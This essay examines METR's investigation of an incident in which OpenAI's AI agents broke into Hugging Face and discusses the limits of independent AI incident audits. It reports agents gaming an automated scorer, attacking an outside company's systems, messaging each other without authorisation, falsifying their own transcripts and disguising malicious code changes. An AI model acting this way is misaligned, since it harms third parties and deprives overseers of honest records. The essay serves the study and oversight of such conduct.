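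The test had two other limits. It could not detect agents that had communicated only outside the main board, although OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same system. OpenAI also supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, and a developer in that position could have hidden an agent from the test by removing both its transcript and its messages. Fingerprints deposited with a neutral host in advance would have exposed such a removal.

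### What the fuller records changed

METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after the second and third visits. Once it had nearly all the transcripts, the team could see who had written and read each message and follow projects involving hundreds of agents. It also learned that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the charts in the published report use the fuller records.

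The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the exercises. The team found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier, but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

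The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI agent read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The team had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

OpenAI deserves credit for extending a two-day visit to six days and for checking the team's estimate instead of disputing it. But the team had no right to return, and if OpenAI had refused to let it back in, the public would have had an account based mostly on transcripts OpenAI had selected, covering less than a third of the activity.

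### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If they averaged 3 million, one person reading day and night would need about 20 years to finish them. The team therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the team could check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, when one attacker disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the analysis did not make the deception clear. The team noticed no outright lies, but METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

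*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the investigation as a real-world test of using AI to guard against AI, which "came up short". That is fair as to the reliability of the analysis, but three people could not have covered this much material in six days without AI. It would have been better to repeat the main searches with an unrelated model. OpenAI might have refused to send its logs to a competitor, but it could have run another organisation's downloadable model on its own machines.

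OpenAI let the team use its models for free, which was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at their lowest level to cost. An auditor without this support would have had to raise the money or read far less. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work by limiting the tokens the models could process per minute. It raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the third, which the team found very helpful. An audit contract should guarantee access to the records and enough computing power, preferably paid for from a budget the developer cannot cut.

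Even with the extra capacity, the team searched all 1,300 transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour but did not have time to read much of the analysis for several of them. Auditors need access to the evidence until they publish, but the team did most of its later writing away from OpenAI's offices, where it could not check details in the records. It reported that one agent had apparently decided to sacrifice its own task to help the others, but could not confirm that the agent had gone through with it.

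### Thirty excerpts and a redaction statement

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Paraphrasing was better than leaving them out, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation, particularly when the dispute is about what an agent intended. The team admitted it did not fully understand some of the passages it paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main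 model.

As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Because METR judged what was important, OpenAI could not remove important information and leave readers thinking nothing was missing. If the two had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, METR could have used the statement to warn readers that it existed. Other auditors could adopt this safeguard with little effort, but it works only if readers trust the auditor to issue the warning when doing so would annoy the company.

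METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini notes that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the exact instructions given to the agents and all the messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. METR's 91-page report quoted many messages and described the instructions in general terms.

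### How independent was it?

Critics argued that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to be independent. OpenAI picked the investigators, set the dates it covered, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could cut the text. It could also decline to invite the same investigators again. Some critics wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency that investigates plane crashes, can demand records and publishes its own conclusions. Others objected that the dates left out what may have been the more serious breach, in which agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

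METR answered part of this in a footnote, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its claims and conclusions. Its researchers also praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and METR told Forlini that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

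METR's candour makes its findings more believable, and the report contains plenty that OpenAI would not have welcomed. But the footnote also confirms the critics' main concern, since an investigator that needs the company to invite it back has a reason to be lenient. A right of access that did not depend on the company's goodwill would remove that reason. Financial auditors also worry about losing clients, but a listed company that drops a harsh auditor has to hire another.

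In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately on 9 September, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Blumenthal asked, among other things, whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood.

### What a fuller inquiry would need

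On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder summarises it, with what the team received.

| What METR asked for | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
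| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data, for example to count similar incidents | Nothing |
| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing |

The missing items would help explain why the agents misbehaved. METR wanted to know whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had rewarded similar behaviour, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether OpenAI's fixes would address the cause. If the training records showed that agents had often earned high scores by working together to cheat, OpenAI would need to change its training. Better isolation would stop the agents from reaching one another, but they might still be inclined to cheat.

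METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation worked reasonably well as a narrower first stage. The second stage would require OpenAI to give investigators access to its training data and to restore the main model under strict security. Both involve more valuable secrets than the test logs did.

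OpenAI has since agreed to admit outsiders before anything goes wrong. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for the first phase of a programme that places them inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. With employee-level access, the August team could have searched OpenAI's systems for the missing transcripts itself instead of waiting two weeks for the company to supply them.
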